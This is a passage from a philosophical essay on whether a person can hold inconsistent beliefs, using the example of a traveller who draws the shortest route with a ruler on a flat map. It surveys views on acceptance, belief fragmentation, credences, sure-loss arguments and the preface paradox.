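The intuition might also be a sensible approximation. If a flat sheet touches the globe at a person's feet and she walks a distance d, the ground beneath her will be R(1 − cos(d/R)) below the sheet, where R is the earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres and the angle is in radians. For short distances this drop is very nearly d²/2R, so a walk ten times as long produces a drop a hundred times as great. Treating the earth as flat distorts distances much less. One measure of this distortion is how much shorter a straight tunnel would be than the route over the surface, which is about d³/24R² for short distances.

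| Distance over the surface | Drop below the flat sheet | Saving from a straight tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 8 cm | 0.001 mm |
| 10 km | 8 m | 1 mm |
| 100 km | 785 m | 1 m |
| 9,300 km (Berlin to Los Angeles) | 5,660 km | 800 km |

The last row needs the full formulas, since d²/2R would give a drop of nearly 6,800 kilometres. How far a person can treat the earth as flat depends on what she is doing. A surveyor measuring the length of a ten-kilometre road can ignore the curve. If she uses a level telescope to compare heights at the two ends, her result will be off by about eight metres, ignoring the slight bending of light in the air.

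A surveyor who knows this can treat her site as flat without holding conflicting beliefs. She may believe only that the site is flat to within some margin, which is true and consistent with a round earth. Or she may use the false claim that the site is a plane as a premise in her calculations without believing it, which the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman call acceptance. For Cohen, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of reasoning from it, whether or not it feels true. Bratman stresses that people accept claims for particular purposes and need not rely on them elsewhere. Bergamaschi Ganapini's *Belief's Minimal Rationality* gives the example of a lawyer who accepts at work that a client is innocent, whatever the evidence, but does not normally rely on this in private life. The lawyer can harmlessly accept a claim for one purpose and its opposite for another.

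We can tell that the surveyor accepts flatness without believing it because she can say how large an error the assumption causes, will drop it when the job requires, and is not surprised when someone mentions the curvature of the earth. A navigator who draws a straight line on a Mercator map may be in the same position. Straight lines on that map keep a constant compass bearing, so the navigator can choose one for easy steering while knowing that it is not the shortest route.

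The traveller does not meet this standard. Her ruler line is about 1,400 kilometres, or 15 per cent, longer than the shortest route. That error might be acceptable in a rough estimate of the flight time, but she took the line to be the shortest route, and she will be surprised when someone stretches a string across a globe and it passes over Greenland. She had set no limit on how far she would rely on the earth being flat, because she had not noticed that she was assuming it. Unconscious acceptance of a flat earth would be a policy that she never adopted and cannot describe, which is hardly what Cohen had in mind.

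### Belief as a guide to action

Some philosophers would count the traveller's state as a belief just because it guides what she does. On one such view, which Gendler associates with Robert Stalnaker among others, a person believes a claim if she is inclined to do what would generally get her what she wants, provided that the claim and the rest of her beliefs were true. The traveller wants the shortest route, and she would find it by using a ruler on her map if the earth were flat and the map drawn to scale. When she sets her watch for Los Angeles, she acts in a way that would succeed if the earth were round, so on this view she would have both beliefs.

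*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, by Marley-Payne, defends an action-based account of belief for cases in which someone's speech and conscious judgement suggest one belief and the rest of her behaviour suggests the opposite. Philosophers whom Marley-Payne calls intellectualists count only the state behind the speech and judgement as a belief. Gendler argues that this state responds better to evidence, and Stephen Stich argues that it combines more freely with other beliefs. Marley-Payne replies that our mental states meet both conditions imperfectly, so the two conflicting states are equally good candidates for belief. The traveller's case gives this reply some support, because she failed to connect her conviction that the earth is round with the question about the route, where she needed it.

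Even if action reveals belief, it isn't clear which belief her action reveals. The ruler would find the shortest route only if the earth were flat and the map showed it to scale. Her line on the map could mean that she believes the earth is flat, but it is equally good evidence that she believes straight lines on maps are the shortest routes. She could believe that about maps without picturing the earth as flat, just because nobody had told her otherwise. To conclude that she believes the earth is flat, we would want signs of that belief in different tasks. If she also gave distances that fit together only on a plane, and thought that a plumb line in Sydney was parallel to one in Berlin, a belief in a flat earth would explain all of this. Carbon looked for something like this in people's distance estimates, but the results fit an oversized globe about as well as a plane.

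Eric Schwitzgebel judges belief by the whole pattern of what a person does, which casts some doubt on the traveller's belief that the earth is round. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he describes Juliet, a white philosopher who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions suggest otherwise. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) holds that fully believing a claim requires living accordingly as well as endorsing it intellectually. Gendler mentions his term for states that fall short of this, "in-between" beliefs, in which it is not quite accurate to say either that the person believes something or that she doesn't. His examples include gradual forgetting and failing to think things through, and the second describes the traveller rather well. On this approach, she might have a single, incomplete belief that the earth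 is round rather than two contradictory beliefs.

That seems too harsh as a general description of her. She explains time zones by the roundness of the earth, expects a ship to disappear hull first and would bet heavily against a flat earth. If a few mistakes about routes meant that she only partly believed the earth is round, hardly anyone would fully believe anything in geography. Ordinary usage also supports saying that she believes it. Bergamaschi Ganapini cites studies by Rose and colleagues in several cultures and languages, in which people judged what someone believed by what she sincerely asserted and disregarded her other behaviour. By that standard the traveller believes that the earth is round, despite the line on the map.

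The anthropologist Dan Sperber draws a different distinction, between intuitive and reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and from inferences that people make without noticing, and people rely on them without thinking about why they hold them. People hold reflective beliefs for reasons they have in mind, such as that a teacher said so and teachers know, and they can hold them while only half understanding them. For a child who has just learned at school that the earth is round, the round earth is a reflective belief, and any flat picture she has would be the intuitive one. Sperber counts both as beliefs, so his distinction would not remove an inconsistency between them. But it suggests why someone might not feel the inconsistency, since the child can reason about what her teacher said without drawing on the assumptions she uses to find her way home. Unlike the child,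 the traveller uses the round earth to work things out for herself, but she has not used it for everything.

### Must a person be able to revise a belief?

The intuition's persistence may be a reason to deny that it is a belief. Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that rationality requires someone who believes p to revise the belief if she has strong enough evidence against it and nothing else undermines that evidence. Helton also holds that rationality can require this only if the person is able to do it with her current psychological mechanisms and skills. It follows that a state the person could not revise in the face of such evidence is not a belief. Helton suggests that such a state may be a supposition, a pretence or a thought that the person merely entertains.

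On Helton's view, people must be able to revise their beliefs, but they need not do so willingly or often. The ability need not be under voluntary control, just as people can fall asleep but not by deciding to. Skills that a person has yet to learn do not count, so someone who can't read Mandarin has no duty to correct a belief because of a Mandarin text, even if she could take lessons. Strong feelings do not remove the duty. Helton imagines a juror who finds a defendant repugnant, dwells on the incriminating evidence and wrongly believes him guilty. The juror should change his mind even if his dislike prevents it, because he still has the mechanisms and skills to do so.

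The hardest case for Helton is her own example of Sheryl, who learns from good evidence that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this idea, though the rest of her thinking is intact. The market moves to Sundays, her friends repeatedly tell her so, and she even comes across it on a Sunday. She still says that the market is on Fridays, arrives every Friday with her shopping bags, and draws conclusions from the idea. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes that the market is on Fridays.

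Most people would probably say that Sheryl believes her idea about the market, and Helton admits that her own view is surprising. She replies that none of the usual signs of belief, which are sincerely saying something, acting on it and reasoning from it, guarantees that a person believes it. A man may sincerely deny that his husband is unfaithful while really believing it. A person pretending to be an elephant swings an arm like a trunk without believing that it is one, and a geometry student reasons from a supposition to refute it. Helton's example of all three signs together is Carolyn, a teenager in a novel who says, acts and reasons as if her uncle were a vampire, to cope with the fact that he abuses her. Carolyn's fantasy is plausibly not a belief. But it has a purpose that explains why someone might call it a pretence, and Sheryl's idea has no such purpose. Sheryl's case seems a better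 reason to doubt one of Helton's premises than to deny that she believes what she says.

When the traveller sees the string on the globe, she immediately gives up her claim that the flight passes over New York, so that claim can be a belief by Helton's standard. But next month she may use the ruler again to plan a trip to Tokyo. If no evidence can rid her of this tendency, Helton would say that it is not a belief but something else that keeps producing beliefs, each of which she can correct when someone points it out. This is a natural description of the traveller, whatever one thinks of the Sheryl case.

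Bergamaschi Ganapini sets a weaker standard. She objects to requiring beliefs to behave mostly rationally, because many beliefs do not respond to evidence, fail to combine with others or have no effect on what people do. She also objects to counting every sincere assertion as a belief, since that would make beliefs harder to distinguish from states such as imagination. She proposes that a belief can be recognised by what happens when the person detects that it is irrational. This again fits the traveller's claim about the route, which she treats as a mistake once she notices the conflict. It does not fit the surveyor's assumption, because the surveyor has nothing to correct when reminded that the earth is round.

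A more radical reply is that belief requires no minimum of rationality. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels accept that norms of rationality apply to everyone who has beliefs, but deny that anyone must meet them even slightly in order to have beliefs. They argue against David Lewis, who held that a creature must be at least minimally rational to have beliefs. In their view, ordinary human irrationality differs only in degree from more extreme forms, and we can conceive of communities whose beliefs are not even minimally rational. If they are right, this is a problem for Helton's view too, since some people in these communities would presumably lack the ability she requires for belief.

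Smithies and colleagues' permissive view probably does not count the flat-earth intuition as a belief. They hold that we experience our beliefs as feelings of conviction, which we can know about by introspection. The traveller feels sure that her line is the shortest route, but she feels no conviction that the earth is flat and would be astonished to hear that she believed it. Quilty-Dunn would object that introspection is a poor guide to which states are beliefs, and a philosopher who judges belief by action would not be persuaded by her astonishment. Still, on the views of Smithies and colleagues, Helton, and Bergamaschi Ganapini, her claim about the route can count as a belief, while there is much less support for saying that she believes the earth is a plane.

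### Which cases are inconsistent

The person walking to the station has no inconsistent beliefs, because someone can correctly believe that the ground is flat enough for a walk. The surveyor has none either, because she knows where her assumption of flatness fails. The same is true of someone who shivers at the thought of hanging off the bottom of the globe, as long as she draws no conclusions from it.

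The traveller has inconsistent beliefs, whether or not she believes that the earth is flat. She believes that the earth is a globe, that Berlin and Los Angeles are roughly where the atlas puts them, and that the straight line between them on her map is the shortest route. These three beliefs cannot all be true. If she also believes that the earth is flat, the contradiction is more direct, but one line on one map is not enough to show that she believes this.

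It is harder to find someone who holds the inconsistent beliefs knowingly. Suppose the traveller has learned about great circles but still uses the ruler. If she has in mind that the line will be too long, and uses it because it is quick, then like the surveyor she doesn't believe it is the shortest route. If she does believe it is the shortest, her knowledge of great circles is not affecting her judgement at that moment, although she could explain them if asked.

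## How can one mind hold both beliefs?

The traveller's belief about her ruler line conflicts with other things she believes, but the philosopher Donald Davidson thought it was hard to attribute conflicting beliefs to one person. We work out what people believe by looking for beliefs and desires that would make sense of what they say and do. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson argues that we cannot do this one belief at a time. Nobody can believe that a piece of ice is melting without having many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid. An interpreter therefore has to start by assuming that the other person is mostly consistent and mostly right, which Davidson calls charity. The more inconsistencies the interpreter finds, the weaker the grounds for attributing any particular belief to that person.

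Davidson accepted that people are sometimes inconsistent, and thought that only a divided mind could explain it. Normally, when one of a person's mental states causes another, the first is a reason for the second. In irrational thinking, the first causes the second without being a reason for it. For example, a young man's wish for shapely calves causes him to believe that he has them, but the wish is no evidence for the belief. Causes of this kind are common between two people. If someone grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden, and the neighbour comes in for a closer look, the gardener's wish helped cause the visit but was not the neighbour's reason for it. Davidson proposed that parts of a single mind can affect one another in the same way. Each part must be more consistent than the whole, and the parts can overlap.

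The traveller has no wish for her line to be the shortest route, so she is not like the young man. She is more like another of Davidson's irrational people, who has a sufficient reason to change his mind and doesn't change it. But Davidson's theory explains little about her, because he draws the boundary between two parts of a mind wherever reasons stop having their proper effect. Saying that a boundary separates her knowledge of the globe from her ruler line therefore only restates that the knowledge has no effect on the line.

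Davidson also admitted that dividing the mind conflicts with charity, since the division is meant to allow inconsistencies that an interpreter following charity should avoid attributing. *Davidson on rationality and irrationality* (1999) makes the related objection that a divided mind does not fit Davidson's holism, the view that a belief has its content only through its links with other beliefs. The conflict is mild in the traveller's case, because she has nearly all the same beliefs about cities, oceans and aircraft whether she is looking at a map or a globe.

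O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, replies to Davidson that people could be inconsistent on a large scale and still make sense to us. He imagines a city called Gullible, whose inhabitants think it a moral duty to believe whatever anyone tells them. They have found out for themselves that the world is spherical, and mischievous tourists have told them it is flat, so they believe both. They hold many other such pairs of beliefs. A Gulliblian will argue that meat is murder and then eat steak tartare with the tourists, or say he expects no rain and take his raincoat. O'Brien holds that we can understand these people because we can imagine living by their moral code.

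The example proves less than O'Brien wants. We take the raincoat as a sign that the man expects rain only because we assume that he has ordinary, consistent beliefs about what raincoats do. If he believed both that they keep water out and that they let it in, we could infer nothing from his taking one. But we can explain how the traveller holds both her beliefs without relying on this objection. According to O'Brien, Davidson allows that a person can have contradictory beliefs if most of her beliefs are consistent, if something keeps the conflicting ones apart, and if she can recover from the conflict. Most of the traveller's beliefs are consistent, and she corrects her route when someone stretches a string across a globe. We still need to explain what keeps her conflicting beliefs apart.

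### Nassau Street

The best-known answer comes from a mistake Lewis made about his own town, Princeton. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he reports that he used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs could not all be true, because even with that leeway, an east–west street and a north–south railway would be at least 50 degrees from parallel.

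Egan imagines behaviour that would show that Lewis has all three beliefs. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is walking along Nassau Street, and along the track when he is on the train. To get from the street to the railway or back, he sets off at right angles to whichever he is on, as if the two were parallel.

Lewis explained the inconsistency by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment described a possible town, one where the street and railway both ran east–west and the other where both ran north–south. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

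The theory also solves a problem in classical logic, where every claim follows from a contradiction, so a person with inconsistent beliefs seems committed to believing everything. Under Lewis's definition, a person believes a claim if and only if it is true according to at least one compartment. He therefore believed each of the three claims about Princeton but never their conjunction, because no compartment contained it. Drawing a conclusion from two or more premises is safe only if they all come from the same compartment.

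This helps explain why the traveller can agree halfway along her line that the earth is round and still finish drawing it. The belief that the earth is round may be in both of her compartments, like Lewis's belief that street and railway were parallel. At the wall map she combines it with the belief that a ruler finds the shortest route. Those two beliefs are compatible, because every straight line on a gnomonic map of the globe is a shortest route, but her map isn't gnomonic. She could discover this by comparing the map with a globe, but she doesn't do so while she is drawing the line.

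Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's comparison, in which a person's beliefs guide them like an atlas of maps instead of a single map. Lewis walked around Princeton confidently, following one possible picture of the town and then another.

The same explanation covers cases in which nobody is inconsistent. Egan's Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." She has the information but can only recognise it, not recall it. In a real case, a power cut stopped the film a friend of Egan's was watching, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity and that the whole house had none. In much the same way, the traveller knows the earth's shape but fails to use that knowledge.

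A person can use two compartments at the same moment. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker about a student, Ron, who plays excellent chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. Greco, in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, discusses a tennis player who wrong-foots her opponents with cross-court shots but describes her own tactics wrongly. Greco argues that belief rather than reflex guides her shots, because she adapts them to her other beliefs and her desires. We therefore need to say which compartment a person uses for each activity, as well as when. The traveller might explain time zones to a friend while ruling her line, and we would need different compartments for her talk and her drawing.

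### A credence function for each kind of choice

Elga and Rayo (2021) turn this idea into a theory of decision in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. The standard theory gives each person one credence function, which assigns every claim a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 and obeys the laws of probability. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence in that outcome. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

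The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby, and Watson should obviously look at it. But the standard theory implies that Watson is already certain of the answer, so looking would be wasted effort.

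Relaxing the laws to require only that people respect obvious inferences, by being at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise, would not be enough. Many long proofs consist entirely of obvious steps, and anyone whose single credence function respected each step would be at least as confident of the last line as of the first, however surprising that last line was. Elga and Rayo therefore give each person several credence functions.

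1. Sort the person's choices into kinds, or "choice conditions". For someone doing a crossword, these might be working on it with the word "dreamt" in mind and working on it without.
2. Give each condition its own credence function, which obeys the laws of probability. In the first condition the solver is confident that an English word ends in MT, and in the second she isn't.
3. When she has to choose, find the condition she is in. The function that belongs to it is the active one.
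4. Work out the expected utility of each option from the active function alone. She should choose the option with the highest.

Suppose the traveller walks two kilometres across Berlin with a town plan, then goes home to plan her flight on the wall map. On the walk, she has to judge whether a ruler on the plan would show the shortest route. She is right to be almost certain that it would, since the earth's curve makes no practical difference over two kilometres. She can be just as certain while thinking about the globe, so her walk gives us no reason to think she has a second function.

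The flight is different. Let S be the claim that a ruler on the wall map finds the shortest route. The ruler line is 10,700 kilometres long, and on the map the arc over Greenland measures nearly a quarter more. If S were true, the arc would be about 13,200 kilometres long instead of 9,300. Assume she only wants a short flight. If her credence in S is 0.9, the expected length of the arc is 0.9 × 13,200 + 0.1 × 9,300, or 12,810 kilometres, so she should choose the ruler line. If a globe on the table lowers her credence in S to 0.01, she should choose the arc.

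| Choice condition | Credence in S | Expected length of ruler line | Expected length of arc | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall map and ruler | 0.9 | 10,700 km | 12,810 km | Ruler line |
| Globe on the table | 0.01 | 10,700 km | 9,339 km | Arc |

The credences are invented, but the traveller needn't be nearly certain of S to make the mistake, because she favours the ruler line whenever her credence in S is above about 0.36. At both moments she chooses sensibly given the active function, though whether it is good for her to have two such functions is a separate question.

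### Separate stores in memory

Elga and Rayo do not claim that the rows of such a table match parts of the mind, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that the mind has separate stores of information. They contrast this with the popular picture of a "web of belief", in which all of a person's beliefs form one network that she uses as a whole.

| | Web of belief | Separate compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One store | Many stores, which a person can reach independently |
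| Conflicts | Any change leads to adjustments until everything is consistent | A conflict prompts revision only if both beliefs are in the same compartment |
| Scope of revision | All beliefs together | Normally one compartment at a time |
| Copies | One of each belief | Possibly several, in different compartments |
| Hardest beliefs to change | Those that would require the most other changes, such as beliefs about mathematics | Those with the most copies, such as the belief that one is a good person |

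Bendaña and Mandelbaum take some of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and salivates when it hears the bell. In another room the experimenters ring the bell without bringing food until the dog stops salivating. When they take the dog back to the first room, it salivates at the bell again, although it has learned nothing new. Psychologists call this renewal. They have found it in people too, and even after 160 trials without the reward. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the training in the second room left the first room's association untouched. They give a similar explanation for why implicit biases return shortly after experimenters reduce them.

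Renewal shows that an old response can persist after it seems to be gone. It is weaker evidence for separate stores, because the dog might have a single store and remember that the bell means food in one room and nothing in another.

If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, the string on the globe corrects only the copy of the mistake that the traveller is using at the time. She may have other copies, left over from years of town plans and school atlases, and she could rely on one of these when she plans next month's trip to Tokyo. Helton would take the mistake's return as a sign that something other than a belief causes it. But the mistake could also return because the traveller has several ordinary beliefs, each of which she would give up if she compared it with a globe.

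### Inconsistency without compartments

Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that inconsistent beliefs need an explanation of this sort. They ran two experiments, fixing their predictions in advance. In the first, which had 500 participants and included the questions about whales, they used another set of questions about the US Capitol riot. They asked in which month the United States certifies the presidential vote, on what date in 2021 rioters stormed the Capitol, and what official event the rioters interrupted. Participants could answer "I don't know", which was never counted as inconsistent, so the experiment probably missed some conflicts. At the end, everyone saw all three questions again with their own answers. Of those who had seen the questions in the order that kept the relevant knowledge out of mind, 23 per cent wanted to change something, compared with 10.7 per cent of the rest. About 70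 per cent of those who made changes changed an answer that was causing an inconsistency.

Some participants might only have understood a question differently the second time. The other experiment tested this with 274 people, who each answered one set of questions like those about whales and one deliberately ambiguous set, like those about whether all ducks lay eggs. Inconsistent answers were common in both, at 21.9 per cent for the whale type and 37.7 per cent for the ambiguous type. Of the participants who were inconsistent on the ambiguous questions, 87 per cent afterwards blamed the way they had read the question and 8 per cent blamed their answers. On the whale type, 56 per cent blamed their reading and 42 per cent their answers.

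More than half of the apparent inconsistencies about things like whales may have been misunderstandings, though people may also find it more comfortable to blame a question than themselves. By Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest count, 8 per cent of participants gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and admitted that their answers were at fault. That figure is modest, but these were general-knowledge questions on which nobody had a motive to be inconsistent.

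Sommer and Lombrozo explain the results by which beliefs memory makes accessible. Nobody could check all their beliefs against one another, because a truth table for just 100 simple claims would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, a number with 31 digits. People can only compare the beliefs that come to mind together, so inconsistencies among the rest remain. On this view, it is consistency that needs explaining. Sommer and Lombrozo add that compartments would do little to explain the whale example. If people sort their beliefs by topic, beliefs about whales, mammals and hair surely belong in the same compartment, and if every belief has its own compartment, the idea of compartments explains nothing.

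Lewis would not have sorted beliefs by topic, since his own conflicting beliefs were all about the layout of one small town. The two explanations may be more similar than they seem. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two stores of beliefs but access to only one at a time, and having one store but access to only half of it. They admit they have no idea how to tell a bad search of memory from bad organisation.

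Sommer and Lombrozo did not question people again weeks later, but doing so might help explain the inconsistency. If those who realised that whales have hair still knew it a month later, they had probably just never noticed the inconsistency. If the old answer came back whenever they met the questions in the old order, as the dog's response came back in the old room, separate copies would be a better explanation. The traveller's relapse over Tokyo is more like the dog's, but she is an invented example, and nobody seems to have run this test with maps and globes.

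### Do compartments explain anything?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that talk of compartments only redescribes the behaviour. Suppose we say that a person acts as if a claim is true whenever the compartment containing it is active. Norby finds no meaning for "active" here except that the compartment's beliefs are guiding what the person does. The supposed law is then only that a person is disposed to act as if the claim is true when she is disposed to act as if it is true.

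Psychologists can say more about when a belief will guide someone, but Norby thinks their findings make compartments unnecessary. Whether a memory comes to mind depends on how recently and how often the person has used it, and on cues around her. These factors affect each memory separately. A picture of an octopus may remind her of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even though one memory system handles both.

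Norby also considers the weaker claim that someone who believes a thing will act on it in some circumstances. This doesn't distinguish belief from mere acceptance, because people also sometimes act on things they don't believe. For example, if a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may talk about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep the conversation going, even though you know the tooth isn't gold.

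In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) concede that a table with a separate row for every situation would only list a person's dispositions and would explain nothing. They therefore ask for conditions broad enough to describe the person systematically, yet narrow enough to capture most of those dispositions. As an analogy, they describe two phone books with the same listings, one sorted by name and the other by number. Someone who knows how a book is sorted can predict a whole class of questions that a reader could quickly answer with it, without knowing how the printer made it.

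On this reply, a compartment explains something if several mistakes appear and disappear together. Suppose the traveller also places the halfway point of her flight too far south, thinks an aircraft over Greenland has strayed off course, and draws the route from Berlin to Tokyo as a straight line on the map. If one look at the globe corrected all these mistakes, saying that she has a wall-map compartment would be informative. If each mistake needed its own correction, Norby would be right about her. The gold tooth is a smaller problem, because you would not be surprised to learn that the tooth isn't gold, whereas the string on the globe does surprise the traveller. Norby allows that further conditions might separate belief from acceptance, but thinks a theory of belief should distinguish them by what belief does.

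### Knowing about the conflict and keeping it

Lewis changed his beliefs as soon as he put them together, and the people who had been inconsistent about whales tended to want to change an answer. Someone who says she knows the earth is round but still treats it as flat is different, because she has noticed the conflict and it remains. Lengbeyer responds to two philosophers who think compartments cannot explain such people.

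Simon Evnine allows that a few people have divided minds. His example, from Peter Geach, is a Japanese astronomer who sometimes treats the sun as a god and at other times as an object of research. But he thinks people generally need a single body of beliefs, so that they can use anything they know whenever it is relevant. If a mental state has no effect when it is relevant, it is hard to see why we should call it a belief.

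Lisa Bortolotti objects that compartments can explain an inconsistency only while the person doesn't have both beliefs in mind. On that account, she argues, a person who brings both to mind must try to reconcile them, yet some people notice an inconsistency and leave it alone. Her main example is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between a safe and a risky way of fighting a disease. Their preferences reversed when the experimenters described the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved, and they would not change their answers even after the experimenters explained the reversal to them.

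Lengbeyer replies to Evnine that a belief can be relevant to a topic without being relevant to the task. The roundness of the earth is relevant to the topic whenever the traveller thinks about getting from one place to another, but knowing about it doesn't help in crossing Berlin. Lengbeyer holds that people store ideas in clusters tied to familiar kinds of activity, so that they can quickly find what they need. A person can then keep both a simplified idea and the accurate one for years, because they don't use the two together. Lengbeyer thinks the distinction between the two kinds of relevance also applies to the disease experiment, where the two descriptions concern the same topic but may present people with different practical problems.

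This reply works best for the traveller's walk, where she has no inconsistent beliefs to explain. At the wall map, the shape of the earth is relevant to her task as well as to the topic, because it determines which route is shortest. Lengbeyer's clusters may still explain why she ignores the earth's shape there. A wall map looks like a large town plan, so it brings to mind the ideas that have always worked with them.

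Bortolotti's objection is harder to answer. Lengbeyer says that people shift rapidly from one belief to the other without noticing, but that doesn't explain why someone who has noticed the conflict would keep both. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory explains this better, because on their view a person normally revises one compartment at a time. The traveller may know that she tends to draw straight lines, much as people know that they tend to write last year's date in January. But she reflects on this tendency while she is thinking about globes, when her beliefs about routes are already correct, and she is no longer thinking about globes by the time she returns to the wall map.

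Mental compartments can explain how a person can know that her beliefs are inconsistent and still keep them. They can't explain how someone could believe, at the same moment and for the same purpose, that the straight line on the map is the shortest route and that the arc is shorter, though it is doubtful that anyone ever does. The ordinary traveller, who forgets about the arc each time, might be helped more by a reminder pinned to the map, where she would see it when she starts to measure, than by another lesson about the globe.

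## Must rational beliefs be consistent?

A reminder pinned to the map would be pointless if nothing were wrong with the traveller's beliefs. Philosophers who think rational beliefs must be consistent think something is wrong, because at least one of her beliefs about the globe, the cities and the ruler must be false. They also argue that inconsistent beliefs together imply every other claim, and that acting on them can guarantee a loss.

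### Error, explosion and sure loss

We want our beliefs to represent the world accurately, but as Steinberger (2017) points out in *Consequence and normative guidance*, at least one belief in any inconsistent set must be false. This is so whether or not the person ever uses them together. One of the traveller's beliefs would be false even if she never looked at a map and a globe in the same year.

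But the argument doesn't show that inconsistent beliefs are irrational, because nearly everyone has some false beliefs, and one mistake doesn't make a person irrational. Someone could avoid every error by believing nothing, so avoiding error can't be all that matters. It also matters what a person would have to give up to make her beliefs consistent. The traveller would only have to give up a false belief about rulers, but other people would lose much more.

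The second argument comes from classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose someone believes that the earth's surface is a plane and also that it isn't. The first belief implies that either the earth's surface is a plane or Berlin is in Brazil, because an "either–or" claim is true if one half of it is. Her second belief rules out the first half, so together her beliefs imply that Berlin is in Brazil. Pinto (1995) sets out and responds to the worry that, if nothing were wrong with inconsistent beliefs, a person who had them could give a good argument for any conclusion she liked.

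Nobody reasons like this, and Harman (1984) explains in *Logic and Reasoning* why nobody should. Logic is about which claims follow from which, while reasoning is a way of changing one's view and can mean dropping beliefs as well as adding them. If a person's beliefs imply that Berlin is in Brazil, she should give one of them up. Even when a conclusion isn't absurd, there may be no point in drawing it, since a mind that stored every trivial consequence of its beliefs would have no room for anything else. The argument also fails if the person never puts the conflicting beliefs together.

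The argument from sure loss is about credences, or degrees of belief. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, characterise Bayesian epistemology by its demand that credences obey the laws of probability. One defence of this demand, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She should be willing to pay €0.60 for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and the same for one worth €1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends €1.20 and gets back €1, whatever the weather.

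Keeping beliefs in separate compartments doesn't protect a person from this kind of loss. In the earlier example, the traveller's credence that a ruler on the wall map finds the shortest route was 0.9 at the map and 0.01 beside a globe. At the map she would pay €90 for a ticket worth €100 if the ruler works. Beside the globe she would sell the same ticket for €1, and so lose €89 whether or not the ruler works. People who sell at a loss because they have learned something new need not have been irrational, but the traveller knew about globes all along, and a dealer who understood her habits could repeat the trade every month.

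Few people meet such a dealer. The traveller is more likely to waste fuel on an extra 1,400 kilometres, and she would do so because one of her beliefs is false, even if it conflicted with none of her others. Harman also doubts that people can reason with probabilities except in special cases, because the memory and calculation required can grow exponentially. And even someone whose credences obey the laws of probability can have inconsistent beliefs.

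### A book with a mistake in it

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, shows how. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 100 claims. She has checked each one carefully and has a credence of 0.99 in it. If the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, her credence that all of them are true should be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Her credence that the book contains a mistake should be about 0.63.

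| Claims in the book | Credence that all are true | Credence that at least one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

If the book makes 500 claims, the historian has better grounds for believing that it contains a mistake than for believing any one of the claims. But if she believes all 500 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false, her beliefs are inconsistent. Her credences still obey the laws of probability, so no dealer could use them to guarantee her a loss. The argument from sure loss therefore gives her no reason to make her beliefs consistent, whatever it proves about credences.

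The argument from guaranteed error still applies, but she has no good way to act on it. She could deny that the book contains a mistake, but that denial would almost certainly be false. She could stop believing all 500 claims, but then she would lose about 495 true beliefs to remove about five false ones. She could drop only a few, but she has no idea which ones are wrong. Steinberger concludes that rationality requires inconsistency in a case like this. Harman makes the same point about a person's beliefs as a whole, saying that anyone who is rational and knows that people make mistakes ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false.

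Historical mistakes tend to come in groups, because one unreliable archive can spoil twenty claims, so a book without mistakes is more likely than the table suggests. But few historians would be confident that they had written one. A defender of consistency can reply, as Sharon Ryan does, that the historian isn't fully justified in believing the individual claims. That seems hard to accept, because the historian has checked these claims more carefully than most people check anything.

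### A hundred letters

Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, argues that a notion of belief that demands more than a high credence would not save the consistency requirement. Littlejohn identifies belief partly by the emotions that depend on it. A man who dislikes dogs can fear that there is a dog in the yard without believing that there is, but he can't be upset that there is one unless he believes it.

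Statistics alone don't seem to justify emotions of the second kind. Suppose all but one of the prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and your Uncle Vic was there. If there were enough prisoners, you could be almost certain that Vic took part, but it would be unreasonable to blame him on that basis. A letter from Aunt Agnes, who saw him do it, would justify blaming him even if it left you slightly less certain. Littlejohn explains the difference by saying that the letter, unlike the numbers, can give you knowledge. On this view, a belief is rational if it is likely enough to be knowledge.

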